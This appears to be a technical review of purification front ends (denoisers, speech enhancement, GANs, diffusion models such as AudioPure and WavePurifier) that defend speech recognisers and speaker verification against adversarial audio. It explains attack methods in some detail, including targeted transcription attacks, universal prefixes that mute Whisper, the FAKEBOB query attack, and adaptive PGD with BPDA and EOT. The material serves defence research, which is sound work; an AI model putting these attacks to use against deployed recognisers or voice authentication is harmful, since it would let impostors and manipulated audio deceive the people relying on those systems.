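# Learned purification front ends for speech and audio models: denoisers, speech enhancement, GANs and diffusion

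## What a purification front end is and how it is attacked

A purification front end, or purifier, is a trained neural network that cleans or rebuilds a recording before a speech or audio model receives it. It is meant to remove adversarial perturbations, which are small changes an attacker computes and adds to the sound so that the model gives a wrong answer while a human listener notices little or nothing. The model may be a speech recogniser that turns speech into text, a speaker verification system that checks whether a voice belongs to a particular person, or a classifier that identifies which command from a fixed list was spoken. Researchers have built purifiers from denoisers, speech-enhancement networks, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models.

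*Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) showed that an attacker can alter any waveform so that the DeepSpeech recogniser transcribes it as whatever phrase the attacker picks, at up to 50 characters per second of audio. The altered waveform is more than 99.9% similar to the original, which can be speech or music. The attack can also make the recogniser transcribe speech as silence, even though people still hear the words.

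Newer recognisers are still vulnerable to attack. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, tested the base version of Whisper, a widely used recogniser, on read English speech with amplitudes scaled to run from −1 to 1. Whisper got 5.25% of words wrong on the clean recordings and 5.21% when random noise of up to 0.001 was added to each sample. A computed perturbation under the same limit raised the error rate to 38.46%. The two disturbances degrade the sound by a similar amount, so the extra errors must come from the direction of the change. Attackers also no longer need a new perturbation for each recording. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes universal acoustic prefixes, which are fixed snippets of sound that can mute Whisper or manipulate its output whatever speech follows.

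### The defended pipeline

Without a defence, the system applies the downstream model F to the recording x, computing F(x). Adding a purifier P changes the computation to F(P(x)) and leaves F unchanged. The defended pipeline is this composite, treated as a single function.

That last point explains most of the appeal. The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers train F on adversarial examples until it resists them. They have to generate those examples and retrain for every model they want to protect, and the protection may carry over poorly to kinds of attack absent from the training. A purifier asks for none of this. An operator can put it in front of a recogniser that belongs to someone else. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, placed one diffusion purifier, AudioPure, in front of five different command classifiers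 without retraining any of them. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, trained a purifier with the help of one speaker verification network and then attached it to three others, where error rates on attacked recordings came out between 0.70% and 2.90%. (Their attacker ignored the purifier in that test, which turns out to matter a great deal.)

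A purifier also alters clean recordings, which can make recognition less accurate. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) put a vocoder, a network that resynthesises speech from a compressed spectrum, in front of the DeepSpeech 2 recogniser. The recogniser's word error rate on unattacked speech rose from 10.9% to 14.1%.

### What the attacker knows

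Attackers differ in how much of the defended pipeline they account for. A purifier-unaware attacker has the full weights of F but doesn't know that P exists. This attacker computes a perturbation on F alone, and the evaluators then pass the result through P. Papers often call such tests "white-box" because the attacker sees all of F, and readers can easily assume that the label covers the purifier too. Bai and colleagues test both cases. One of their baseline defences adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the waveform. It keeps the error rate at 3.80% against their "white-box" attacker, who knows only the verification network, but the error rate is 41.60% when the attacker also accounts for the added noise.

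A transfer attacker lacks even F, so they compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one. Success rates vary widely. Żelasko and colleagues transferred targeted perturbations between two recognisers with different architectures. The chosen phrases never appeared in the transcripts, although one recogniser still got 81.2% of words wrong. Speaker recognition looks more vulnerable. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports transfer success rates of 34% to 68%, except against one commercial verification service that resisted the attacks.

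Query-based attackers use the outputs of the live system. FAKEBOB, introduced by Chen and colleagues, needs only the similarity scores that a speaker recognition system returns. At each step it makes 50 copies of the current recording, adds a different small random noise to each and submits them all. It then averages the noises, weighting each by the loss its copy produced, to approximate the gradient that the attacker cannot compute directly. The attack made two open-source systems accept the recording as a chosen target speaker 99% of the time. On a commercial product it succeeded every time, with fewer than 2,500 queries on average. When a purifier is in place, the queries pass through it, so the attacker estimates the gradient of F(P(x)) even without knowing that P exists. However, a purifier that behaves randomly adds variation to the scores, which makes the estimate less accurate.

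An adaptive attacker knows the purifier and attacks it and the model together. In the usual threat model, set out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker has full access to the model's architecture and weights and to the defence, but knows only the distribution of the random numbers the defence will draw at test time, not their values. The most demanding version is the full-gradient attack, which backpropagates through every step of the purifier without approximating any of them.

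*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to attackers who are unaware of the defence "necessary but not sufficient" and says there is no justification for studying such attackers. This standard is fair for any claim of security, because a purifier that many people use will not stay secret. It is a little severe for someone who only wants to weaken perturbations already in circulation.

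### PGD, BPDA and EOT

Most of the attacks in this field build on projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let y be the correct answer and let L be a loss that grows as the model's output moves away from y. Starting from a point near the original recording, the attacker repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(F(xₖ), y) ) )

At each step, PGD works out whether raising or lowering each audio sample increases the error, moves every sample a small step α in that direction, and then pulls back any sample that has moved too far from the original. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that answer and moves the samples in the direction that lowers the error instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD is close to the best possible attack that uses only gradients. On image classifiers, they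 restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same example and kept reaching nearly the same loss.

The perturbation budget defines "too far". An L-infinity budget limits the change at each sample. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can change a few samples a lot and leave the rest alone. With an L2 budget, the update divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. Wu and colleagues use an L-infinity budget of 0.002 and an L2 budget of 0.253. A change of 0.002 at every one of 16,000 samples, which is one second of audio at a common sampling rate, has an L2 length of 0.253.

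The formula above describes the purifier-unaware attack. To make it adaptive, the attacker replaces F(x) with F(P(x)), and the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

∇ₓ L(F(P(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇𝓏 L(F(z), y), taken at z = P(x)

Here J(x) is the Jacobian of the purifier, a table of how much each output sample changes when each input sample changes. The right-hand factor shows which changes to the purified sound would worsen F's performance. The Jacobian converts those into changes to the original recording, with less weight on changes the purifier will remove.

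Sometimes the attacker cannot get J(x), because the purifier contains a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative, or because computing it takes too much memory. The backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues introduced, runs the real purifier forwards and uses the derivative of some simpler function on the way back. The usual choice is the identity:

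∇ₓ L(F(P(x)), y) ≈ ∇𝓏 L(F(z), y), taken at z = P(x)

When computing the gradient, and only then, the attacker treats the purifier as if it did nothing. This is a reasonable approximation because a purifier's output resembles its input, so P(x) ≈ x. Using this kind of approximation (BPDA) and related techniques, Athalye and colleagues fully broke six of nine defences published at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 and partly broke a seventh.

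Randomness calls for another device. If the purifier draws fresh noise r on every run, the gradient from a single run may help against that draw and no other. Expectation over transformation, EOT, averages over n runs:

∇ₓ E[ L(F(Pᵣ(x)), y) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(F(Pᵣᵢ(x)), y)

The result points towards a perturbation that works on average across the purifier's random draws. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) devised the method for physical objects in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treating camera angle and lighting as random. They 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. BPDA and EOT solve different problems, and an attacker can combine them by averaging approximate gradients.

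### Measuring the damage

The standard measure for classifiers is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under attack. Wu and colleagues' undefended digit classifier has 100% accuracy on clean recordings but 1% robust accuracy after 100 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. For example, an adversarially trained version of the classifier reached 71% under the L-infinity budget it was trained on and 65% under the L2 budget.

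Speech recognition needs a measure that accounts for partly correct transcripts. Word error rate (WER) is the number of words the recogniser substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters. Insertions can raise either rate above 100%, and Żelasko and colleagues report one case of 485.7%.

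WER can be measured against the true words, where a high value means that the attacker has ruined the transcript, or against the attacker's target phrase, where a low value means that the attacker got the phrase through. Żelasko and colleagues report both. A targeted attack on undefended DeepSpeech 2 succeeded by both measures, with a WER of 5.1% against the target and 102.4% against the true words. With the vocoder in front of the model and an attacker who did not know about it, WER against the target rose to 101.8%, so the phrase no longer got through. But WER against the true words was still 48.0%, more than three times the figure for unattacked speech through the same vocoder, so reporting only WER against the target would overstate the defence's success.

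Speaker verification systems compute a similarity score and accept the speaker if it clears a threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine users. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. Researchers also use it to evaluate detectors of fake or adversarial audio. Bai and colleagues report that a 50-step attack raises the EER of their undefended system from 1.25% to 69.35%. Random guessing would give 50%, so impostors now tend to score higher than the real speakers. For FAKEBOB, which targets one fixed threshold, they report the attacker's success rate instead.

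### A worked example

A two-dimensional example shows how a purifier can look much stronger than it is. Let F be a linear classifier with weights w = (1, 3) that outputs "yes" when the score w · x is positive. The input x = (1, 0) has a score of 1. The attacker wants the smallest L2 perturbation that reduces the score to zero.

Without the front end, the best direction for the attack is opposite to w. The perturbation (−0.1, −0.3) has length 0.316 and lowers the score by 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

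Adding a purifier that deletes the second coordinate makes the defended pipeline's score equal to the first coordinate alone. An attacker who accounts for the purifier can use (−1, 0), which has length 1.0. An attacker who keeps the old direction and only makes the perturbation larger needs (−1, −3), which has length 3.16, and nearly all of that length is in the coordinate that the purifier deletes.

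| Attack | L2 perturbation needed | Gain over the bare model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 0.316 | – |
| Defended pipeline, attacker accounts for the purifier | 1.0 | about 3 times |
| Defended pipeline, old direction scaled up | 3.16 | 10 times |

The purifier makes the attacker's job about three times harder, but a test with the old direction overstates this as ten times. The gap between the two figures also depends on the type of perturbation limit. An L-infinity limit applies to each coordinate separately, so needlessly changing the second coordinate doesn't restrict changes to the first. Both attackers therefore break the undefended model at 0.25 and the defended one at 1.0. In real networks, an outdated gradient can weaken the attack even under this limit, because it can also have the wrong sign at many samples.

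BPDA with the identity does no better than the old direction here. It runs the purifier on the forward pass, but its gradient is still (1, 3), so it also needs an L2 perturbation of 3.16. The true gradient of the pipeline is (1, 0). An attack described as adaptive can therefore still fail to account for what the purifier does. Prescott and colleagues found a similar problem with neural audio codecs, compression networks that replace sounds with entries from a learned codebook. They attacked Whisper behind three different codecs using identity BPDA combined with EOT. At a budget of 0.005, word error rates were only about 7%, and the attack had made little progress even on its own objective. A smooth approximation of the codebook lookup gave the attacker a better gradient, and the error rates rose substantially at most codec settings.

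Even an adaptive evaluation by a defence's own designers can overstate its robustness. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their designers had tested with adaptive attacks, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the original claim. They advise attacking the full defence, including any preprocessing, wherever possible. For a purifier, then, it is more informative to know what the attacker differentiated than how the attack was labelled.

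## How the purifiers work: denoisers, speech enhancement, GANs and diffusion

A purifier should return something close to the clean speech whether or not the recording carries a perturbation. The designs differ mainly in how much of the recording can reach the output. A denoiser keeps most of it and removes what resembles noise, whereas a GAN generates new sound and uses the recording only as a guide. Diffusion purifiers add random noise and then remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation as well.

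### Denoisers and speech-enhancement networks

Engineers developed speech enhancement to clean up noisy calls and recordings long before anyone used it against attackers. Training needs only clean speech, because the developer adds the noise. The developer takes a clean recording s, adds noise v, feeds s + v to the network and adjusts the weights until the output ŝ is close to s. If closeness is measured by squared error, the best possible network returns an average of the clean recordings that could have produced the input, weighted by how likely each one is. Where the input leaves fine detail uncertain, averaging blurs it, which is one reason developers add other losses.

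Many enhancers use a U-Net to map an input waveform to an output waveform. A U-Net has an encoder that shortens the signal in stages and a decoder that lengthens it again. Skip connections copy the output of each encoder stage to the matching decoder stage, so fine detail, including that of a perturbation, can bypass the narrow middle of the network.

Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual-based Deep-Learning Denoiser as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems*, used a network of this kind called DEMUCS, which also has a sequence model at the end of the encoder. They started from a public speech enhancer and fine-tuned it for ten epochs on a sum of three losses:

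loss = 0.45 · ‖s − ŝ‖₁ + 0.45 · Σᵢ STFTᵢ(s, ŝ) + 0.45 · ‖Φ(s) − Φ(ŝ)‖₁

The left-hand term compares the waveforms sample by sample. The middle term compares spectrograms computed with the short-time Fourier transform (STFT), which cuts the sound into short overlapping windows and measures the strength and phase of each frequency in each window. The middle term uses only the strengths. It adds a relative error, which depends mostly on the loud parts of the spectrogram, to an error between logarithms, which gives the quiet parts more weight. Sreeram and colleagues compute this term with windows of 240, 600 and 1,200 samples, because short windows show when a sound happens and long ones separate neighbouring frequencies. Because the middle term ignores phase, only the waveform term directly penalises phase errors.

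In the right-hand term, Φ denotes the internal activations of a separate, frozen network trained on people's judgements of whether two recordings sounded the same. Sreeram and colleagues reason that if the output sounds closer to clean speech, it will resist attacks that people cannot hear. But if Φ matches human hearing well, an inaudible perturbation adds almost nothing to this term, so the term does little to train the purifier to remove it.

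*Characterizing Speech Adversarial Examples Using Self-Attention U-Net Enhancement* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2020) adds attention to the decoder of a waveform U-Net. At each moment, an attention gate compares the current features with those of earlier moments, converts the similarities into weights and uses them to mix the features. The idea is that speech at one moment constrains what can plausibly follow, and a perturbation tends to disturb those dependencies. The network separates its input into a speech waveform and a perturbation waveform.

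Conv-TasNet uses masking instead. A learned filter bank turns short pieces of the waveform into feature vectors, and a stack of convolutions estimates a factor between 0 and 1 for each feature. The network multiplies each feature by its factor, and another learned filter bank converts the result back into sound. The network can therefore reduce features but not add new ones.

### What to train a denoiser on

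The noise used in training matters at least as much as the architecture. Sreeram and colleagues used white and pink noise at signal-to-noise ratios of 18 to 30 dB, so the noise had between about an eighth and a thirtieth of the speech's amplitude. Yang and colleagues began with louder, more varied noise, adding 40 kinds to 30 hours of speech at 0 to 15 dB. Such data is easy to produce and does not tie the denoiser to one recogniser. But adversarial perturbations are not typical of ordinary noise, so the training data may contain nothing like them. When Yang and colleagues ran enhancers trained on ordinary noise on adversarial recordings, the signal-to-noise ratio rose but the scores for perceived quality and intelligibility fell.

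They then added adversarial examples to the training. With x as the noisy input and J as the training loss, their objective was

0.34 · J(x, s) + 0.66 · J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), s)

so about two thirds of the weight fell on inputs with a one-step adversarial perturbation.

A developer can also train a denoiser on a fixed set of adversarial examples, generated once and paired with the clean recordings. Wu and colleagues trained a Conv-TasNet this way to compare with their own purifier. They attacked the undefended digit classifier with 100 steps of PGD and trained the denoiser on the results for 30 epochs. These examples exploit the weaknesses of the classifier alone. Adding the denoiser creates a new pipeline with its own weaknesses, which the training set doesn't cover.

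Wu and colleagues therefore tried a further stage, in which they froze the classifier, generated new attacks on the whole pipeline with ten steps of PGD, and updated only the denoiser. This is adversarial training applied to the purifier instead of the recogniser. The developer again needs gradients from the downstream model, and the trained denoiser may suit only that model.

Wu and colleagues made adversarial training data without a classifier. They perturbed recordings to change their mel-scaled spectrograms as much as possible within the perturbation budget, then fine-tuned their diffusion purifier to undo the changes. The fine-tuning did not improve robustness.

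### GANs that search for a match

A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the latent vector, into a sound or spectrogram. The discriminator learns to distinguish G's output from real examples, and G learns to make that distinction harder. After training on clean speech, G should produce only output that resembles clean speech.

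Defense-GAN, which began as a defence for image classifiers, exploits this property. It never passes the recording x through a network. It searches for the latent vector whose output lies nearest to x,

z* = argmin ‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives G(z*) to the downstream model. The search usually runs by gradient descent from random starting points. Whatever the attacker does to x, the output is always something that G can generate, and the perturbation can affect it only by changing which z wins the search.

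The drawback is that G must be able to generate something close to every legitimate recording, which is hard for audio. Wu and colleagues built a Defense-GAN around WaveGAN, which generates raw waveforms, and the classifier then got only 8% of clean digits right. Listening tests by Kong, Ping and colleagues (2020), in *DiffWave*, suggest that WaveGAN's output is too poor to come close to many of the recordings it needs to match. On a five-point quality scale, people gave its spoken digits 2.03, compared with 3.39 for a diffusion model's digits and 3.72 for real recordings.

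Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2021), in *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems*, moved the search from waveforms to spectrograms, which have fewer dimensions. Their pipeline converts the recording to a spectrogram, searches for z*, generates a new spectrogram from z* and converts that back to sound.

In the search, they replace squared distance with a quantity derived from the chordal distance, which compares two spectrograms through the eigenvalues of a matrix decomposition. The chordal distance sometimes needs a correction term. Earlier work had found this term to be large for adversarial spectrograms and small for clean or merely noisy ones, so they search for a z that makes it small. They also train the generator against several discriminators to keep it stable, because a previous version could fail on recordings longer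 than about six seconds.

Converting the generated spectrogram back to sound requires a phase for every frequency in every window, which the spectrogram lacks. Esmaeilpour and colleagues use the Griffin-Lim method, which starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the waveform until its spectrogram approximately matches the generated one. They don't directly use the phase of the attacked audio.

### GAN vocoders

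A vocoder is a much faster way to use a GAN, because it needs no search. It resynthesises speech from a compressed spectrum, usually a mel spectrogram, which groups frequencies into bands that widen towards the high end, roughly as human hearing does. Żelasko and colleagues used Parallel WaveGAN, whose generator turns random noise into a waveform, guided by the mel spectrogram. They trained it on 100,000 utterances with two losses. One comes from a discriminator that judges whether the waveform sounds real. The other is a spectral loss at several resolutions, much like that of Sreeram and colleagues, and it keeps the output near the original and makes training steadier.

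In a typical setup, which Kong and colleagues use for their vocoder, the spectrogram has 80 bands and a new column every 256 samples, so it stores 80 numbers for every 256 in the waveform. This compression removes phase entirely, along with any difference between frequencies that share a band.

Discarding the original phase does not protect speech models that start by computing a mel spectrogram themselves, as many do. If the vocoder reproduced its mel spectrogram perfectly and the downstream model computed the same kind of spectrogram from the output, the model would receive exactly what it would have received without the vocoder, including the perturbation. Any benefit for such a model must therefore come from the vocoder's errors. Because the vocoder learned from clean speech, it may reproduce the odd patterns of an attack less faithfully than it reproduces ordinary speech.

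### Diffusion: adding the noise

A diffusion model learns to undo the gradual addition of random noise. *A Review on Score-based Generative Models for Audio Applications* (2025) traces these models to two approaches. One trained networks to reverse a chain of small noising steps, and the other trained them to estimate the score, the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest. Researchers later used stochastic differential equations, which describe random change in continuous time, to show that the two approaches are versions of the same method.

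AudioPure, the purifier of Wu and colleagues, uses DiffWave, the waveform diffusion model of Kong and colleagues. Step n shrinks the recording very slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance βₙ. There is no need to run the steps one at a time, because their combined effect has a simple form:

xₙ = √ᾱₙ · x + √(1 − ᾱₙ) · z

Here z is standard Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each sample, and ᾱₙ is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₙ). In AudioPure, x is the incoming recording, attacked or not, and the purification depth n* is the step at which noising stops.

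The amount of noise follows from the schedule of β values. For the version of DiffWave that generates spoken digits, Kong and colleagues used 200 steps with β rising in a straight line from 0.0001 to 0.02. The increase per step is 0.0199/199 = 0.0001, so βₙ is simply n × 0.0001. At depth 1, the noise has variance 0.0001 and standard deviation 0.01. At depth 3:

ᾱ₃ = 0.9999 × 0.9998 × 0.9997 = 0.99940

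√(1 − ᾱ₃) = √0.00060 = 0.0245

The recording keeps 99.97% of its amplitude. The table extends the calculation to other depths. Its third column assumes speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The last column gives the time Wu and colleagues measured for purifying and classifying about one second of audio on a single graphics card. Classification without the purifier took 0.10 seconds.

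| Depth n* | Standard deviation of added noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 20 dB | 0.55 s |
| 2 | 0.0173 | 15 dB | 0.79 s |
| 3 | 0.0245 | 12 dB | 1.02 s |
| 5 | 0.0387 | 8 dB | 1.48 s |
| 7 | 0.0529 | 6 dB | 2.01 s |
| 10 | 0.0741 | 3 dB | 2.68 s |

Wu and colleagues use depth 3 by default, where the noise is about twelve times their L-infinity budget of 0.002. This noise doesn't completely mask the perturbation, because it spreads evenly over 16,000 dimensions while the perturbation points in one direction. Along that direction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0245, and a perturbation that uses the full L2 budget is ten times as large, with a length of 0.253. A listener wouldn't hear the perturbation under the noise, but a model sensitive to that direction might still detect it, so much depends on what the network does next.

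### Diffusion: taking the noise away

DiffWave's network, written ε_θ, receives a noisy recording and the step number n, and estimates the noise z. For each training example, Kong and colleagues draw a clean recording, a random step and random noise, combine them with the formula above, and minimise the squared error

‖z − ε_θ(xₙ, n)‖²

The diffusion model is a denoiser trained to estimate white noise added to recordings at 200 levels. Dividing its noise estimate by −√(1 − ᾱₙ) gives the score, which points towards more probable recordings, so removing the noise also moves the recording in that direction.

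One reverse step goes from xₙ to xₙ₋₁:

xₙ₋₁ = (1/√(1 − βₙ)) · ( xₙ − (βₙ/√(1 − ᾱₙ)) · ε_θ(xₙ, n) ) + √β̃ₙ · z′

β̃ₙ = βₙ · (1 − ᾱₙ₋₁)/(1 − ᾱₙ), for n > 1

The step subtracts part of the estimated noise, undoes the slight shrinking, and then adds fresh noise z′. At n = 3, the factor in front of the estimate is 0.0003/0.0245 = 0.0122, which is half of the noise present. If the estimate is right, noise of 0.0122 remains. The fresh noise also has a standard deviation of 0.0122, and since independent noises add by their squares, the total comes to 0.0173. That is precisely the level for step 2 in the table. The next step removes two thirds of this noise and adds 0.0082 of new noise, which brings the level to 0.0100, and the last step removes all the noise that the network still finds. (Kong and colleagues set β̃₁ = β₁, so their formula adds noise of 0.01 even at the end. Many implementations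 of diffusion models leave out this last draw.)

To generate speech, the model starts with pure noise and runs all 200 steps of the reverse process. A purifier runs only the end of that process, starting at step n*, where most of the recording is still intact. Kong and colleagues had already demonstrated something similar with spoken digits mixed with noises absent from the training data, such as a running tap. They fed these recordings into the reverse process at step 25 without adding noise first. AudioPure adds noise to bring the input closer to the training inputs, because those always contained Gaussian noise at the level for their step.

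It is also possible to jump straight to the end. Rearranging the noising formula gives an estimate of the clean recording from a single use of the network:

x̂ = ( xₙ − √(1 − ᾱₙ) · ε_θ(xₙ, n) ) / √ᾱₙ

Wu and colleagues use this shortcut for their certified-robustness experiments, which need a huge number of runs. At depth 1, the shortcut is the same as the ordinary reverse step, except for any final noise. A depth-1 diffusion purifier therefore adds a little white noise and then runs a denoiser once.

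A larger depth n* adds more noise, which hides more of the perturbation but also more of the speech. The network fills in the hidden parts with patterns learned from typical digits, so at a very large depth it could return a clear, natural-sounding "three" in place of a spoken "five". The output also varies between runs, because the purifier draws new random noise once when it adds noise to the input and again during the reverse steps.

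### Two corrections in AudioPure

Wu and colleagues adapted their method from DiffPure, a diffusion purifier for images that uses the continuous-time equations. When they applied those equations to DiffWave, the purified audio still contained a lot of noise and the classifier made more mistakes. They traced the problem to two differences between the equations and DiffWave.

One difference is the amount of fresh noise added in the reverse process. The equations use βₙ as its variance, while DiffWave uses the smaller β̃ₙ. The choice makes little difference on images but matters on audio, as the worked example shows. At n = 3, using βₙ adds noise of 0.0173 instead of 0.0122, which brings the total after the step to 0.0212. The network then removes too little noise, because it treats the recording as if it contained only 0.0173. AudioPure avoids this by going back to β̃ₙ.

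The other difference is in the schedule. DiffPure replaces the list of β values with a straight line in continuous time, and the product ᾱₙ with the exponential of an integral. This approximation works well when there are many small steps and the purifier uses a lot of them, but DiffWave has only 200 and AudioPure uses the first few. With the end points scaled in the usual way, the smooth formula gives noise of 0.0122 at depth 1, 22% more than DiffWave's own schedule. The excess falls to 12% at depth 3 and 4% at depth 10, so the error is largest at the shallow depths AudioPure uses. Wu and colleagues dropped the approximation and took both quantities directly from DiffWave's list.

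### Waveforms or spectrograms

A diffusion model can also purify the spectrogram as if it were a picture. With W for the conversion from waveform to mel spectrogram, the two defended pipelines are

F(W(P(x))) for a waveform purifier

F(P(W(x))) for a spectrogram purifier

Wu and colleagues also built a spectrogram version, DiffSpec, by training an image diffusion model on mel spectrograms of spoken digits. Its output goes directly into the classifier without conversion to a waveform, but it works only with models that accept that particular kind of spectrogram. They found the waveform version more robust overall and suspect this is because the spectrogram holds much less information.

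DiffWave can process recordings of any length with the same weights, while image models typically require a square input of fixed size. DiffWave consists of convolutions, in which each output depends on a few inputs at fixed spacings, and the spacing doubles from layer to layer up to 2,048 samples. By Kong and colleagues' formula, one pass through the 36 layers of the digit model spans 24,571 samples, or about three quarters of a second on either side of each point. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on keywords lasting from 0.48 to 1.92 seconds. Still, training only on single digits gives a model little information about sentences.

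*WavePurifier* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) purifies spectrograms of whole sentences. It computes a spectrogram, sets the phase aside and cuts the spectrogram into square windows. If the last window is too short, it is filled out with data from the one before. A diffusion model purifies each window. The method then joins the windows, restores the original phase, converts the result to a waveform and runs a conventional denoiser over it. Guo and colleagues tested windows 64, 128 and 256 units wide. The widest gave the fewest transcription errors, presumably because the model processes more of the sentence at once.

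Reusing the phase avoids the artefacts of guessing a new one, and the output can go to any recogniser. However, the phase comes from the attacked recording, so part of the attacker's change bypasses the diffusion model. This can affect even a recogniser that uses only the strengths of frequencies. Generally, no waveform has exactly the purified strengths and the old phase, so when the program builds a waveform from them, the phase influences the strengths that the recogniser measures.

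WavePurifier also applies a different depth to each frequency range. It purifies every window three times and takes the range below 2 kHz from one result, 2 to 4 kHz from another and the rest from the last. To choose the depths, Guo and colleagues looked for the lowest value of

CER(purified recording, true words) − 0.1 · CER(noised recording, attacker's phrase)

on examples from three attacks. This rewards recovering the true words and, with less weight, destroying the attacker's phrase. With one depth for all frequencies, the best was 40 steps. (That number doesn't compare with AudioPure's 3, since the schedule differs and the noise falls on a spectrogram.) They then kept the top range at 40 and tried depths from 40 to 60 for the two lower ranges, settling on 56, 40 and 40 from low to high.

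Guo and colleagues conclude that low frequencies need heavy purification and higher ones need only light purification. However, their search tried at most 40 steps for the top range and at least 40 for the others, so it could hardly have found the opposite. They also chose the number of steps for each range using the same three attacks that they later used to test the purifier.

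## What theory guarantees about adding noise and removing it

The mathematical case for diffusion purification rests on a theorem about noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proved it for DiffPure, and Wu and colleagues repeat the proof for AudioPure. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how strongly samples from one distribution p tend to count as evidence against another distribution q:

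D(p‖q) = the average of ln( p(x)/q(x) ) over samples x drawn from p

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Let p₀ be the distribution of clean recordings and q₀ the distribution of adversarial ones. Adding n steps of noise turns them into pₙ and qₙ. By the theorem, the divergence D(pₙ‖qₙ) never increases as n grows. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that more diffusion steps remove more of the perturbation.

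The shortest proof, which appears in *LoRID* (2024), looks at the recording just before and just after one noising step. The divergence between the two joint distributions of this pair splits up in two ways, depending on which member of the pair comes first:

D(pₙ‖qₙ) + 0 = D(pₙ₊₁‖qₙ₊₁) + (average divergence of xₙ given xₙ₊₁)

The zero appears because clean and adversarial recordings go through the same noising step. The last term cannot be negative, so D(pₙ₊₁‖qₙ₊₁) is at most D(pₙ‖qₙ). Nie and colleagues work in continuous time and also show how fast the divergence falls: half the noise rate β(t) times the average squared difference between the two distributions' scores. Their version requires smooth densities that fall off quickly.

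### What the theorem leaves open

The proof does not assume that q₀ is adversarial. If p₀ were recordings of "three" and q₀ recordings of "five", adding noise would bring them closer together too. The theorem establishes that the distributions converge, not how quickly, but a purifier works only if the perturbation disappears at a much lower noise level than the word.

The divergence also describes whole populations, so it can be tiny even when the classifier fails on every altered recording. Suppose an attacker alters one recording in a hundred and the classifier gets every altered one wrong. Then q₀ is at least 0.99 times p₀ everywhere, so the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 1/0.99, and the divergence is at most 0.01 nats even before anyone adds noise.

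If the noise made pₙ and qₙ identical, an exact reverse process would turn both back into clean speech. In practice some difference remains, and a trained network only approximates the exact process. The network was trained on noised clean recordings, not on inputs chosen to mislead it. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that an attacker who backpropagates through the whole purifier steers this network into producing the wrong output. Their theorem is close to a restatement of the chain rule, but it shows a weakness in the usual argument, which depends on the network staying accurate under attack.

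Nie and colleagues do have a second theorem, which covers a single input and includes the reverse process. With high probability, the distance from the purified output x̂ to the clean input x satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C · √(1/ᾱ − 1) + (a term for the size of the network's output)

where δ is the perturbation and C is at least √(2d) for an input with d samples. For one second of audio at AudioPure's depth of 3, the middle term is at least 179 × 0.0245 = 4.4, or 17 times the L2 budget of 0.253. The bound starts at the length of the perturbation and grows with depth, so it can't show that purification brings a recording closer to the original. *DiffSmooth* (2023) halves the constant by skipping the noising step, which still leaves a bound far above the budget. *ADBM* (2024) offers a stronger result for a differently trained diffusion model, whose expected distance from the clean input shrinks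 to zero with its training loss. But a low training loss is no assurance about a perturbation that an attacker designs afterwards.

Experiments on images suggest that looseness is not the bounds' only problem. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) measured attacked photographs before and after diffusion purification. Purification increased the average L2 distance to the clean image from 1.08 to 3.64. It also moved the attacked images as a population closer to the clean ones, which fits the KL theorem, according to a standard measure based on a neural network's features. But across purifiers and depths, this population-level distance had no consistent relationship with robustness.

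### The calculation for one recording

An attacker works on one recording at a time, so the useful comparison is between x and x + δ after noising. Both become Gaussian clouds with variance 1 − ᾱ in every direction, centred on √ᾱ · x and √ᾱ · (x + δ). For two Gaussians of the same shape, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance, a standard formula that *CLIPure* (2025) also uses in analysing purification. Here it gives

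D = ᾱ‖δ‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ))

At depth 3 and a perturbation length of 0.253, this is 0.9994 × 0.0640 / 0.0012, or about 53 nats. The centres are √(2 × 53) = 10.3 standard deviations apart. An observer who knew x and δ would be wrong about once in eight million tries when guessing whether x or x + δ lay under the noise.

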